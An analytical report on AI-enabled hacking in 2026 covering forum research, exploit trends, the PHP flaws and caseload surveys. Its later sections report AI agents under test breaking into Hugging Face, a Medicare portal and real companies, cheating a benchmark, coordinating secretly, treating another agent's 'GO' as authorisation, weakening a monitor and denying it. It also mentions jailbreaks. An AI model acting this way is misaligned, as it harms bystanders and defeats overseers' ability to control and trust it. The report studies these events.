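Computer Weekly reported from the London conference that Ben Collier had found most of these members lacked the skill to commit crimes with AI tools. The finding is based on the judgement of two people who had read a great deal of the material, rather than on a measured percentage. The researchers had asked their language model to mark the threads in which AI had helped someone overcome an obstacle, but it got these labels wrong almost every time, so they did not use its counts.

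They plausibly explain this by noting that beginners in cybercrime already have scripts, exploits and website templates made by others, and that a finished script is more useful to them than a chatbot whose mistakes they can't spot. People who could already program saved time, mostly on ordinary software work. The researchers found no credible account of anyone using a language model to discover a new vulnerability. When one forum member showed how he had used DeepSeek's model to disguise malware, another replied that if this was the next generation, a threat analyst would need to work only an hour a day.

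AI made more difference to fraud and spam. Forum members used it to fill websites with text for advertising income, write e-books, run social media bots and keep up conversations in romance scams. Many of these schemes earn very little per attempt, so they were profitable only in bulk, and people had automated them long before ChatGPT. Members still complained about spending hours editing the output so that the big platforms would not detect it.

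Forum members talked a lot about "dark AI" products, which sellers advertised as models built for crime, but few buyers were satisfied. The apparent makers of one product admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". Interest then moved to jailbreaks, prompts that get a mainstream model to ignore its safeguards, but by late 2024 members were complaining that most of these worked for only a few days or a week. Hughes and colleagues, who are generally critical of AI companies, concluded that the safeguards were working because they add enough cost and nuisance to keep novices from using the models at scale. Some members noted that DeepSeek's model was easier to misuse, which fits the FBI's later remark about the models that ARTEX users preferred.

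### Does the finding still hold?

The researchers later added data up to 10 July 2026, bringing the total to 175,290 threads, and read another 575. Forum members had begun using Claude for coding in large numbers from January, at about the same time as the legitimate software industry. They still used it mainly for generic programming, and used agents for dull administrative work. Beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it. The researchers say they are confident that there was no evidence of major disruption on the hacking side of the underground up to mid-2026.

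That claim covers only people who post on the forums in the archive, which anyone can join. It leaves out invitation-only groups, state hackers and criminals who keep quiet. The Aur0ra gang was giving a coding agent hacking jobs in April and May 2026, within the study's period, but a forum archive would show no trace of this unless a member had boasted about it. The researchers reply that if AI had transformed hacking, a trade in tools and guides would have appeared on the forums by now. This is a reasonable argument about novices, who need such a market, but a much weaker one about a skilled group that builds its own software and doesn't want to share it.

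The data also end too early to show the effects of ARTEX, which appeared that same July, or of the Cairn campaign, which began in late September. Hughes and colleagues argue that the underground rarely invents technology and instead adopts mature tools from legitimate industry, often as a packaged service. A free testing program that plans and runs an attack is close to the kind of tool they would expect criminals to adopt. They describe a similar possibility, a "crime-gang-in-a-box" that lets one person do the work of several. Their theory therefore gives no reason to expect the autumn to look like the spring.

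In Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026), published four days after the forum data end, researchers said that restricted access, high costs and criminals' lack of reason to change their habits were becoming weaker barriers. They pointed to better open-weight models and to underground markets for jailbroken ones. The forum researchers had also seen such products, but had found little discussion of anyone using them successfully. Products on sale suggest that sellers expect buyers, but they are weaker evidence than reports of successful use would be.

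In May, the University of Edinburgh (2026) published Collier's message to industry, "don't panic yet". He thought the immediate danger came from companies and members of the public adopting poorly secured AI systems, which criminals could then easily attack. Help Net Security reports that Google has since counted more than 1,500 vulnerabilities disclosed in AI-related software in the first eight months of 2026, half of them in programs for coordinating agents. The weak systems Collier worried about were therefore common by the end of August, but attackers had demonstrably exploited only a handful of the vulnerabilities.

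### How intrusions begin

Datasets on how attackers get in are a second check on what criminals do, but the main ones disagree. In Verizon's 2026 survey, exploited flaws had overtaken stolen credentials as the most common first step. The National Law Review's *Compromised Credentials Responsible for 50% of Ransomware Attacks* describes a report by the insurer-owned company Beazley Security on the third quarter of 2025. In Beazley's cases, attackers most often logged in to a company's remote-access service with a valid stolen password, and exploited flaws came second.

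Verizon's and Beazley's findings can both be right because they cover different victims. Verizon collects breaches of every kind from many contributors, while Beazley's finding is about ransomware among its own clients. If ransomware crews rely on passwords and spies rely on exploits, the most common method in a dataset depends on how many attacks by each group it contains. Neither dataset extends past October 2025, so neither can be used to measure the effect of the 2026 models.

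Beazley's report gives another reason to be careful with counts. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a public catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, which lists each flaw once, however many victims attackers use it against. The number of these vulnerabilities fell by 26% in that quarter, yet attackers ran several damaging campaigns in the same three months, including one by the Akira ransomware group against a single brand of network device.

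### Twice as many disclosed flaws

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era*, published on 30 September 2026, contains the year's most widely quoted count. Monthly vulnerability disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Google also recorded 141 exploited vulnerabilities in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025, according to Help Net Security.

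Most of the increase in exploitation came from n-days, flaws that the software's maker has already disclosed. These rose from two or three a month to about seven, while zero-days rose from an average of 8 a month to 11. Google suggests that attackers may be using AI to study patches and announcements and quickly turn them into exploits. It presents this as a possibility because attack logs don't record how the attacker wrote the exploit.

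The rise in zero-days is large by past standards, though ITPro called it marginal. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) counted 90 zero-days that attackers exploited in 2025 and found that the yearly total had stayed between 60 and 100 for several years. Eleven a month would make about 130 a year, well above the record. But Google itself warns that monthly exploitation counts are in the tens, so one busy group of attackers or one software maker's release schedule can move them noticeably.

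Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam told ITPro that the number of zero-days might be modest because AI was not yet good enough to find important unknown flaws in widely used software, or because attackers were finding them and keeping them secret. He thought secrecy was less likely, because so many defenders were searching with the same tools. Three weeks later, several of those defenders had found a way to attack PHP, which makes his first explanation hard to maintain.

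Public records can't show how much of the doubling in disclosures is due to AI. A CVE entry has no standard field for saying that AI found the flaw, and cloud companies often repair such flaws in their own systems without requesting a CVE. Google therefore thinks that public data undercount AI's discoveries. Of the flaws Google could identify as probably found by AI, half would let an attacker run commands on the target, compared with 26% of the rest. Google attributes much of that difference to research teams having AI examine sensitive infrastructure, so it doesn't show that AI naturally finds worse flaws.

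A defender's discovery can also add to the count of attacks. An AI research agent called Hacktron found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, and attackers were exploiting it four days after its disclosure. Five more groups had joined them within a week. AI contributed to those intrusions by finding the flaw, but nobody has shown that the intruders used AI.

### The PHP flaws

PHP is a programming language used by about 70% of the websites whose server-side language is known. On 20 October 2026, its maintainers announced that they would release an emergency update the next day for two critical vulnerabilities. According to the Center for AI Safety, several researchers had used AI over the previous months to work out how an attacker could exploit PHP. A successful attack could give an outsider control of the computer hosting a website.

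*The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a newsletter post written that week, collected statements from the people involved, who had found the flaws with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Dan Lorenc, whose team helped to test the fixes, heard on Friday 16 October that something was coming. That night, his team found the problem independently by asking a frontier model, with little other instruction, to look for bad vulnerabilities in PHP. Someone had noticed the 14-year-old bug in 2024 but had not thought it important. AI's main contribution in this case may have been to recognise how dangerous the bug was.

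The plan was to release the fix before disclosing the flaws, but Lorenc released repaired versions early, which revealed the flaws more than six hours ahead of schedule. Some site owners had already acted without waiting for the fix. The message board 4chan stopped accepting posts, Something Awful closed its forums, and the bookmarking service Pinboard and the art site Fur Affinity went offline. The Internet Archive also went down temporarily. Its founder, Brewster Kahle, said that staff had seen attacks, used Claude to write fixes for the archive's older versions of PHP, and run simulated attacks with other models before restoring the site. A team led by OpenAI's Patch the Planet initiative had developed the official fixes. The US National Security Agency told website owners to install them at once or go offline until they could.

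Attackers had started before any of this became public. Between The Hacks' *Black October*, a 30 October essay by the security blogger Chuck Davis, reports that Amazon's decoy servers recorded attempts from 17 October. The attackers may have found the flaws themselves, perhaps with the same kind of simple request that Lorenc's team used, or someone in the growing circle of people who knew may have leaked them. Nothing published so far shows which happened. Either way, keeping a flaw secret until the fix is ready protects defenders less than it used to.

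After the disclosure, the content delivery company Cloudflare detected millions of attempts to exploit the flaws. Attempts take little effort, and automated scanners make most of them, whether or not the target is vulnerable. There is much less evidence of successful break-ins. Davis cites one campaign, documented by the security company Dream, in which an attacker compromised 24 firewalls and a management server by combining the PHP flaws with another flaw. Three of the machines belonged to an environment linked to the US government. The list of sites that went offline doesn't measure break-ins either, since most of their owners were acting in time to prevent one.

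### Which October events involved AI?

The name "Black October" dates from 22 October 2026. Grams IT's *Black October 2026* (2026), a post on a German technology blog, traces it to an X account that had listed ten security incidents from a 48-hour period. The security researcher Florian Roth then posted his own list. The Daily Dot (2026) reported that a Reddit user called those two days the most serious in the history of cybersecurity, while others in the thread replied that AI was simply making old flaws easier to find.

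The lists put very different things side by side. Sorted by what anyone has established about AI, some of the best-known entries look like this:

| Event | Known role of AI |
|---|---|
| PHP flaws | Researchers used AI to find them or to show how to exploit them. Whether attackers did is unknown. |
| Cairn and ARTEX campaigns | AI agents carried out parts of the attacks. |
| Microsoft's largest update, with over 1,400 fixes | Claude apparently helped to find many of the flaws. An update is not an attack. |
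| Malicious version of LiteLLM, a program that connects software to AI models | AI software was the target. |
| Break-in at Railway, a hosting company | Railway linked it to a campaign to steal keys for AI services. |
| Attack on refrigeration in French supermarkets | Speculation only. |
| Weak keys at eMudhra, an Indian certificate company | None reported. The company had made an error in generating keys. |
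| Tampering with the backup program AOMEI Backupper | None reported. |
| Theft of $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance | None reported. |

The Binance theft on 29 October was by far the largest loss in the table. Reuters mentioned it in an account of hacking with AI, but nothing in that account connects the theft with AI.

In the supermarket case, a demonstration of what AI can do filled a gap in the evidence about what the attacker did. Researchers at the security company Claroty found that, with AI's help, they could develop working exploits for the same refrigeration systems in 28 minutes for about $6. This shows that an attacker could have used AI, but not that this one did. AOMEI Backupper is out of place among October's incidents for another reason. Attackers tampered with its update servers between April and July, but the news came out in October. A surge in disclosures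 can therefore partly reflect incidents from earlier in the year.

Grams IT compared October with earlier months, using the totals of new CVEs, Microsoft's monthly updates and CISA's catalogue. It concluded that the month was exceptional for the number of flaws but ordinary for exploitation. The comparison dates from 24 October, so it leaves out the last week, when CISA added a serious flaw in Brotli, a widely used compression component, to the catalogue. The catalogue does not count victims, so it would have looked the same if attackers had used the same flaws to break into ten times as many companies. It also omits intrusions with stolen credentials, such as those that followed the ConnectWise break-in. To find out whether there were more victims, one has to ask the people who respond to incidents.

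### Sixteen firms and their caseloads

Reuters did that in November, when it surveyed 16 incident response, technology and insurance firms with clients in several parts of the world. The Business Times' *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026) carries the full article. Most of the firms reported large increases for October, but they did not all count the same thing:

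| Firm | What the firm counted | Change | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuidePoint | Calls from regular customers for response teams | Fivefold | Not stated |
| Wiz | Requests to investigate suspected breaches | Threefold | Not stated |
| Sygnia | Attacks | Threefold | October 2025 |
| Cisco | Incidents | More than double | Average for 2026 |
| Kroll | Incident response work | Up 72% | October 2025 |
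| Arctic Wolf, eSentire, Veeam | Incidents or critical cases | Up by about two thirds | October 2025 or similar periods |
| LevelBlue | Incident response work | Up 60% | October 2025 |
| Rapid7 | Incidents | Up 41% | October 2025 |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | Incident response work | Up 27% | October 2025 |
| Sophos, Huntress | Incidents | Flat | October 2025 |

Palo Alto Networks and Microsoft also reported increases but gave no figures, and SentinelOne said it had never had a busier month. Guy Segal, Sygnia's chief executive, said that on 29 October alone his company turned away as many victims as it had from January to June. He didn't give the number, which could be small if Sygnia seldom refuses anyone.

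Rapid7's vice-president Christiaan Beek qualified the company's figure, saying that minor intrusions were rising sharply while the number of severe ones stayed level. If Rapid7 had 100 incidents in October 2025, 20 of them severe, it would have 141 a year later, and all 41 additional incidents would be minor. Beek was also wary of the claim that hackers with AI were overwhelming defenders.

He called the increase "a year-long climb in volume", which points to a weakness in most of the table. A comparison with the same month of the previous year can't distinguish a sudden jump from steady growth. Steady growth of about 3% a month would produce Rapid7's 41%, and less than 5% a month would produce Kroll's 72%. Cisco's comparison is more informative because it uses the average for the year so far. At 5% a month, October would have been only about a fifth above that average, but Cisco's caseload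 was more than double it, so something changed fairly suddenly, at least at Cisco.

### Why caseloads and break-ins can grow at different rates

A break-in enters a firm's caseload only if somebody notices a problem and decides to call, and the firm has people free to take the case. Events in October 2026 affected all three conditions.

Worry probably had the largest effect. A company that reads about PHP may ask an outside expert the next day to check whether anyone has broken in. As an invented example, if break-ins rose by 20% and companies became 40% more likely to call about any given suspicion, calls would rise by 68%, close to the increase at several firms in the table. A rise of two thirds in calls is therefore compatible with a much smaller rise in crime. The counts from Wiz and GuidePoint, which are among those that rose most, are also the most open to this effect. Wiz counts suspected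 breaches, and GuidePoint counts calls from regular customers, who may already have paid for help and have little reason to hesitate.

Victims who can't get help also inflate counts of requests. If a company calls Sygnia, learns that Sygnia is full and then calls two competitors, one break-in produces three requests. Counts of accepted cases avoid this, but they can't show further growth once a firm is full. Sophos saw no more incidents than a year earlier, yet its billable hours rose by 23%, so the average case took longer. Precautionary checks would tend to shorten the average, since most of them end quickly. The Sophos figure is therefore some evidence that worry doesn't explain the whole surge.

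A firm's count also depends on who its clients are. A firm whose customers run many public websites would see far more incidents from the PHP flaws than one that protects office computers, and a firm with clients in Japan may have seen more than the average. Mihoko Matsubara of the Japanese telecommunications company NTT told Reuters that attacks there had been "skyrocketing". Huntress monitors its customers' systems continuously and doesn't wait for them to call, but that alone doesn't explain its flat count, because Arctic Wolf and eSentire also sell continuous monitoring and their counts rose by about two thirds. Huntress's many small customers might be the reason, but nobody outside these firms can say why the counts differ without a breakdown by type of client.

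The survey is good evidence that incident responders had much more work in October than a year before. All the firms profit when customers worry, but ten or more competing firms are unlikely to have invented the same trend, and two of them reported no increase in cases even though an increase would have made a better story. The survey is weaker evidence about the number of break-ins, and going by Rapid7's figures, severe break-ins may not have increased at all.

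The figures give almost no information about how much of the increase AI caused. Reuters wrote that AI tools were driving the rise, and experts it consulted blamed freely available agents. None of the firms said how many of its October cases had shown signs of AI, and the Kaspersky investigation showed how an agent can run an attack and leave behind only an ordinary remote-control program. AI may well be the best guess for the cause of most of the increase, but that guess relies on the case reports and the timing. The ARTEX and Cairn campaigns were large and coincided with the increase.

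One anecdote from the survey fits that guess. An American company that Sygnia had turned away tried to pay a ransomware gang, and the gang replied that it was too busy and would come back when it had capacity. If the story is typical, breaking in had become easier while collecting the money still required people, as the experts on friction had expected. But this is a single case, and criminals were also short of time before they had AI.

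### "When every vulnerability is an emergency"

In its newsletter, the Center for AI Safety treated October as a sign of what was to come. It argued that AI had played a significant role in many of the month's incidents, and that their growing frequency had closely followed the growth of AI's hacking skills. October provided strong evidence that AI uncovers more flaws and good evidence that it lets one attacker work on many targets at once, but the evidence that it turns unskilled people into attackers is still weak.

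The newsletter also stated without qualification that AI had caused disclosures to double. Google's researchers believe that AI is measurably changing the pace of discovery, but they can't tell from their data how much of the doubling it explains. Two things that rise together over one year may or may not have a common cause. Spending on the search for flaws also rose over the same period, as it had at the companies in Project Glasswing.

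Chuck Davis had a different concern about the same month. "When every vulnerability is presented as an emergency, the word *emergency* stops helping," he writes in Between The Hacks. He accepts that the PHP and Brotli flaws were real threats that deserved quick action. But he complains that advisories, vendors and headlines tell organisations to patch everything immediately, without separating how bad a flaw could be from whether the organisation runs the affected software, whether an outsider can reach it, and whether anyone is attacking it yet.

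Davis's best example is a Broadcom announcement about its VMware products. Broadcom rated the announcement critical because some of the flaws in it scored as high as 9.8 out of 10 on the industry's severity scale, but it also covered a logging fault that scored 2.7. A scanner or bulletin that copies the overall rating would issue the same emergency ticket for both. Davis objects to the large numbers about PHP for a similar reason. The share of websites that use PHP, which the Center for AI Safety quoted, includes sites that were already patched, had other protection or had settings that make the attack impossible. It shows how far the damage could spread in principle, but a company can't use it to judge its own exposure.

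Google's figures support him on the value of setting priorities. Google rated about 3% of the flaws disclosed in 2026 as high risk, and these included 75 of the 141 that attackers exploited. A defender who dealt with those first would have covered about half of the exploited flaws with a thirtieth of the work. The advantage may be smaller in practice, since Google may raise a flaw's rating after attacks begin. A company that dealt only with the high-risk group would also have missed the other 66 exploited flaws.

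Security leaders were struggling with too many warnings well before October. In August, Axios' *AI cyber threats give security leaders decision fatigue* (2026) reported that four months after the Mythos announcement, many companies were still debating where to spend money and which controls to prioritize. Rushing also carries risks, and Grams IT argues that Microsoft's recent updates have been so faulty that faster patching is the wrong remedy for Windows systems in particular.

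Davis's method is harder to use when attackers move fast. He wants defenders to give great weight to evidence that attackers are using a flaw, but that evidence takes time to appear. Attackers tried the PHP flaws for four days before the public heard of them. In the BeyondTrust case, a company that waited for reports of exploitation would have had only days to patch. The faster AI turns a published fix into an exploit, the more defenders have to decide from exposure alone. A company can at least determine its exposure in advance by keeping a list of what it runs and what the internet can reach.

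Davis and the Center for AI Safety also address different readers. The Center is concerned with damage to the internet as a whole, for which the total number of flaws matters most. Davis writes for a team with more tickets than it has time to handle. Neither had much to offer the volunteer who runs a comic-strip wiki in the evenings and has no tickets to prioritize. The National Security Agency's blunt advice to patch at once or switch the site off was probably more useful to that person than either.

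## Break-ins by AI agents under test

In the attacks described so far, a person had decided to break in. In 2026, agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into organisations that nobody had told them to attack. Many AI safety researchers took this as evidence that AI systems may not stay within the limits people set for them. Many security practitioners saw this as a problem they had known about for decades, in which test systems are badly isolated and poorly monitored.

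### The break-in at Hugging Face

From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI's agents ran commands on dozens of servers belonging to Hugging Face, an online library of AI models and datasets. They collected credentials and obtained a limited amount of private data. OpenAI had been testing the agents on ExploitGym, with reduced safeguards so that it could measure their full ability. It had tried to cut the test environment off from the internet, but the isolation failed.

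According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from a research model that the company never intended to release. OpenAI had intended the agents to work separately, but they improvised a message board. They rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible. Of the tasks they discussed with each other, 93% were among the 198 (out of 898) in ExploitGym that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

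*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a six-day investigation at OpenAI by three outsiders, two from METR and one from Redwood Research. In a summary of their findings, Greenblatt writes that about 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 joined the attack. The agents had found a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task within four hours. They then worried that the automated scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating, and their most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check for cheating, so the break-in didn't improve their scores.

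OpenAI missed several chances to stop its agents. One of its teams saw the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May. A monitoring tool flagged further activity on 27 June, but the run continued, according to the security news site CyberScoop. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it. The company concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security. Alignment means getting a model to do what its makers intend.

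The outside investigators read about 1,300 records of what the agents did and took no payment, so the account of the agents' behaviour doesn't depend on OpenAI's word alone. But Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. Their agreement also left out the safeguards. The account of how the safeguards failed comes from OpenAI, with help from CrowdStrike.

### Six runs out of 141,006

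After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. It found six runs, the earliest in April, in which models had entered the systems of three real organisations in total. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models were doing hacking puzzles run with Irregular, the company behind FrontierCyber. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

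The three models behaved differently when they saw signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 entered one company's systems in four separate runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It recognised in every run that the company was real, and carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. Its written reasoning had noted that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but then concluded that the setting was staged, partly because the calendar said 2026.
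- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". This explanation serves Anthropic's interests because it sells the models, but it also published the evidence against the explanation, including Opus 4.7's persistence. It admitted that the lengths Mythos 5 went to fell short of ideal behaviour, such as trying to get money to pay for a phone number so it could open an account. The two organisations Anthropic had reached by 30 July hadn't noticed the intrusions.

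### The Medicare portal

An AI agent broke into an Australian government website during a research task rather than a hacking test. OpenAI had asked it to research public spending on medicines. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it failed to get non-public data from one health agency and turned to a statistics portal run by Medicare, the public health insurer. It got into the portal and retrieved public and non-public files, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models.

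OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the effects relatively minor. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese was more concerned about how the agent had behaved. He said the portal had refused the agent's requests and the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. He also wanted to know why the government's systems had missed the breach, Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports.

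### "This is Tuesday"

Security practitioners often scorned the talk of rogue AI. Egon Rinderer, a senior vice-president at the IT management company NinjaOne, called OpenAI's first account of the Hugging Face incident a marketing piece. "None of this is something that good malware hasn't done in the past," he wrote for Cyber Daily, allowing only that the agents may have had some awareness of context. A post published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, listed the stages of the attack and described them as routine: "This is Tuesday." It recommended defences that practitioners already recommend, such as dividing networks and strictly limiting outgoing traffic.

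Others focused on the people in charge. WeLiveSecurity, the blog of the security company ESET, described "a human failing to control the AI agents involved". Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, asked The Stack why the agents had any path out of the test environment, and said that proper monitoring would have raised an alarm the moment they left. OpenAI later confirmed part of his suspicion, admitting that its system for monitoring models' reasoning had not covered these tests. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasised the missed warnings, a failure that can happen with any kind of intruder.

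Rinderer's comparison with malware overlooks who chose the target. Malware writers decide what their code should attack, but nobody at OpenAI had chosen Hugging Face. The age of the techniques is a good reason to expect old defences to work against them, but it doesn't explain why the agents attacked a bystander.

### Beyond what anyone asked

Two people interviewed for Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* disagreed about whether the agent had gone rogue. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, said it had not: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought "rogue" was fair if it meant behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, without any malicious goal. He said hacking another company was "definitely on the list of not okay" ways to finish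 the task.

The agents' written reasoning supports Hobbhahn. One noted that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", then weighed the risk against the goal. Another paused because its instructions didn't cover harm to real systems, but when a different agent posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, it treated this as authorisation. Some agents refused to take part and called the attack unethical. Poor isolation gave all of them the opportunity to attack, so it can't explain why only some took it.

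Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, gave her personal view in a Planned Obsolescence post: "It's a major warning shot, and might be the last one we get". Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued in Fortune (2026) that policymakers who focus on release dates overlook the models that companies use internally, and that these models can harm outsiders before any customer has access.

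These researchers worry about what a model will do when it gets stuck, which capability scores can't show. A high score on ExploitGym means that a model can write exploits. Anthropic's models got into real companies with basic techniques, so a test of advanced hacking would have predicted poorly which of them would stop.

Reactions to the incident didn't always match people's professions. Joshua Saxe, who worked on AI cybersecurity at Meta, told Scientific American that people would come to see it as a turning point for AI safety. Stephen Casper, a Harvard professor who studies AI policy, complained about the weak isolation and monitoring.

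### Who set the goal?

The Washington Post argued, according to the Greek site Enikos, that people set the goals both when criminals use AI agents to rob a company and when researchers test agents on hacking. It found the independence, ingenuity and speed with which the agents pursued those goals alarming, but said that worrying about rogue machines with goals of their own distracts from the danger that people can now use very capable software against each other. The newsletter Big Technology also thinks that people using AI are more likely to cause a disaster than AI acting alone.

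The Post is right about where the goals came from. Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a test that OpenAI had given them. But most researchers who worry about losing control of AI worry even if a machine's goal was assigned, because it may pursue that goal by means its makers would have forbidden. The Post concedes that OpenAI's models behaved in ways its researchers had neither foreseen nor authorised.

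The security firm Sophos took a position between the two, writing that the incident had settled whether AI can hack but that nobody had set out to hack Hugging Face. The difference between a criminal's agent and an escaped one matters for prevention, because arresting people or closing their accounts does nothing about an agent whose operator only wanted a test score or some health statistics.

### What should happen after the repairs

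If poor configuration fully explains the break-ins, they should stop once companies close the gaps in their test environments. But if agents also tend to ignore limits, they are likely to keep looking for ways around the remaining ones, including during ordinary work.

OpenAI accidentally ran a small version of this experiment. In early July, before the attack, its security team removed exposed credentials, blocked a known route and rebuilt the internal service that the agents had been misusing. Tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had regained internet access and set up a new message board. This is what the loss-of-control reading predicts, but practitioners can reasonably answer that OpenAI hadn't yet tried proper isolation, because it had patched some holes but left the agents connected to the same service.

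The Medicare case is harder to explain as misconfiguration. OpenAI could not have prevented the break-in by cutting off the agent's internet access, because the agent needed it for its research. Practitioners can still fault the portal, which was an old system with an undiscovered flaw. But there will always be old systems with flaws, and an agent that looks for a way in whenever a website refuses a request will keep finding them.

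A later test by OpenAI supports the practitioners by showing how much the set-up around a model matters. The company measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and standing instructions of the public ChatGPT. But a hundredfold drop would still have left seven of the 700 attackers, and at Hugging Face one agent's discovery was enough for hundreds of others to follow within hours. OpenAI also estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but it was judging that monitoring against an attack it had already studied.

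The most relevant later incident came in October. According to the Center for AI Safety, two OpenAI agents working on internal tasks weakened a system meant to detect misaligned behaviour, and one of them denied it. Better network isolation wouldn't have prevented this. A practitioner would reasonably ask why the agents were able to change the system monitoring them, which is again a matter of configuration.

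These cases make it unlikely that closing the gaps in test environments would solve the whole problem. They don't show how often a current model would try to escape a well-sealed environment, or whether new training has made such attempts rarer. The Decoder reports that METR has called for independent investigations to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether a company's planned remedies address the cause. OpenAI has itself found part of the cause in a training run that contributed to the model. Attempts to probe the test environment became more common during that run, and the training then reinforced them.

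### Why both readings can be true

Siddik describes the behavioural and technical explanations as "two analytical views of one record". A simple formula shows how they fit together:

break-ins = number of runs × chance that an agent tries × chance that an attempt succeeds

Safety researchers mainly worry about how likely an agent is to attempt a break-in, while security practitioners mainly worry about how likely an attempt is to succeed. If a company makes a million runs, an agent attempts a break-in in one of every 1,000, and one attempt in 100 works, the company can expect ten break-ins. Isolation that makes success ten times rarer would cut this to one, and so would training that makes attempts ten times rarer. Doing both would cut it to 0.1. But OpenAI's review after the Hugging Face incident covered billions of training and test runs. At a billion runs, the hypothetical company could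 still expect 100 break-ins even with both improvements.

The chance of success also rises as models improve, even if the configuration stays the same. Practitioners are used to attackers getting better, but here the company is also training the potential intruder. Abhishek Bhardwaj, an OpenAI engineer, had planned for this. The Stack reported that on 1 July, ten days before the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, he told a conference that models might, out of excessive helpfulness, try to take over the machines they ran on.

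The practitioners' remedies are quicker to check. A security team can try to reach the internet from inside a test environment and learn the same day whether the barrier works. Nobody has an equally quick test of whether a model will stay within a limit in a situation its makers didn't foresee. But isolation offers little protection when customers use agents for online research or shopping, because those agents need access to other people's systems.

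OpenAI has adopted both kinds of remedy. It is isolating risky work more strictly, and staff must pause the activity behind the most severe alerts if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. It is also training models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from agents without authority. Monitoring will also need protection from the agents. Greenblatt reports that agents had deliberately produced false output in more than 7% of the records. The examples the investigators saw were easy to spot as tests, and the agents seldom seemed to be trying to deceive people. Even so, incident responders need records that an intruder can't alter.

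Neither reading covers what a company should do for the victims of a break-in. OpenAI had documented the Medicare break-in by 12 August and reported it on 10 September by emailing a public tip-off inbox. It told the Australian government that it had spent the time checking the facts, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Staff at the agency responsible for Medicare first saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

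## Predictions on both sides and how they turned out

Shortly before the Hugging Face break-in, Abhishek Bhardwaj warned that models might take over the machines they ran on, and he was nearly right. But he said only that it might happen, so a summer without such an incident would not have proved him wrong. Many predictions about AI and hacking have this weakness. Only predictions that could have failed can show who predicted well.

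### Ten predictions

The table covers predictions made since 2023 by a named person, organisation or publication. Each prediction had to include either a date or a specific obstacle that later events could remove. Where someone made several, the table lists the most specific one rather than the most dramatic, so that neither side is judged by its worst prediction. "Early" means that the event happened, but later than predicted. The verdicts are as of early December 2026.

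| Who and when | Prediction | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Goldilock, a British security start-up, January 2025 | Malware that adapts by itself and evades current security tools, within two years | Open until January 2027 |
| NCSC, 2025 | AI tools will make attackers better at exploiting known flaws within two years | Borne out |
| Infosecurity Magazine, late 2025 | Invented results and dependence on AI companies will keep AI-run attacks from becoming mainstream | Wrong |
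| Loris Degioanni of Sysdig, December 2025 | A surge in zero-days and automated exploitation in 2026, with "dark AI" as attackers' default | Partly borne out |
| Jason Soroko of Sectigo, December 2025 | The first publicly acknowledged material breach of a Fortune 500 company through prompt injection, in 2026 | Open until 31 December |
| Brad Medairy of Booz Allen Hamilton, March 2026 | Another wave of attacks on flaws without a fix, within 30 to 60 days | Early |
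| Alex Stamos, former security chief at several technology companies, March 2026 | Sophisticated exploits on demand in 6 to 12 months | Borne out, sooner than he expected |
| John Hultquist of Google, June 2026 | A Chinese model as capable as Mythos within six months | Open until the end of December |
| AI Security Institute, 2026 | No model released in 2026 will solve Zero Energy | Wrong |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, September 2026 | A swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months | Open until September 2027 |

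Stamos's prediction came true fastest. Otto (2026), in *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'*, quotes him as saying that AI had become very good at finding flaws, but not yet at writing code that gets past the protections of modern processors. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic announced Mythos, which had written many working exploits for Firefox flaws. The AI Security Institute, which measures what models can do, also underestimated them.

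Stamos also predicted that once Chinese open-weight models matched the American models of March, "every 19-year-old in St. Petersburg" would have the abilities of an elite vulnerability researcher. By July, Kimi K3 had matched Claude Opus 4.6 on the institute's 32-step range. His condition was therefore met on that test, but nobody has yet shown that those abilities have spread as he predicted.

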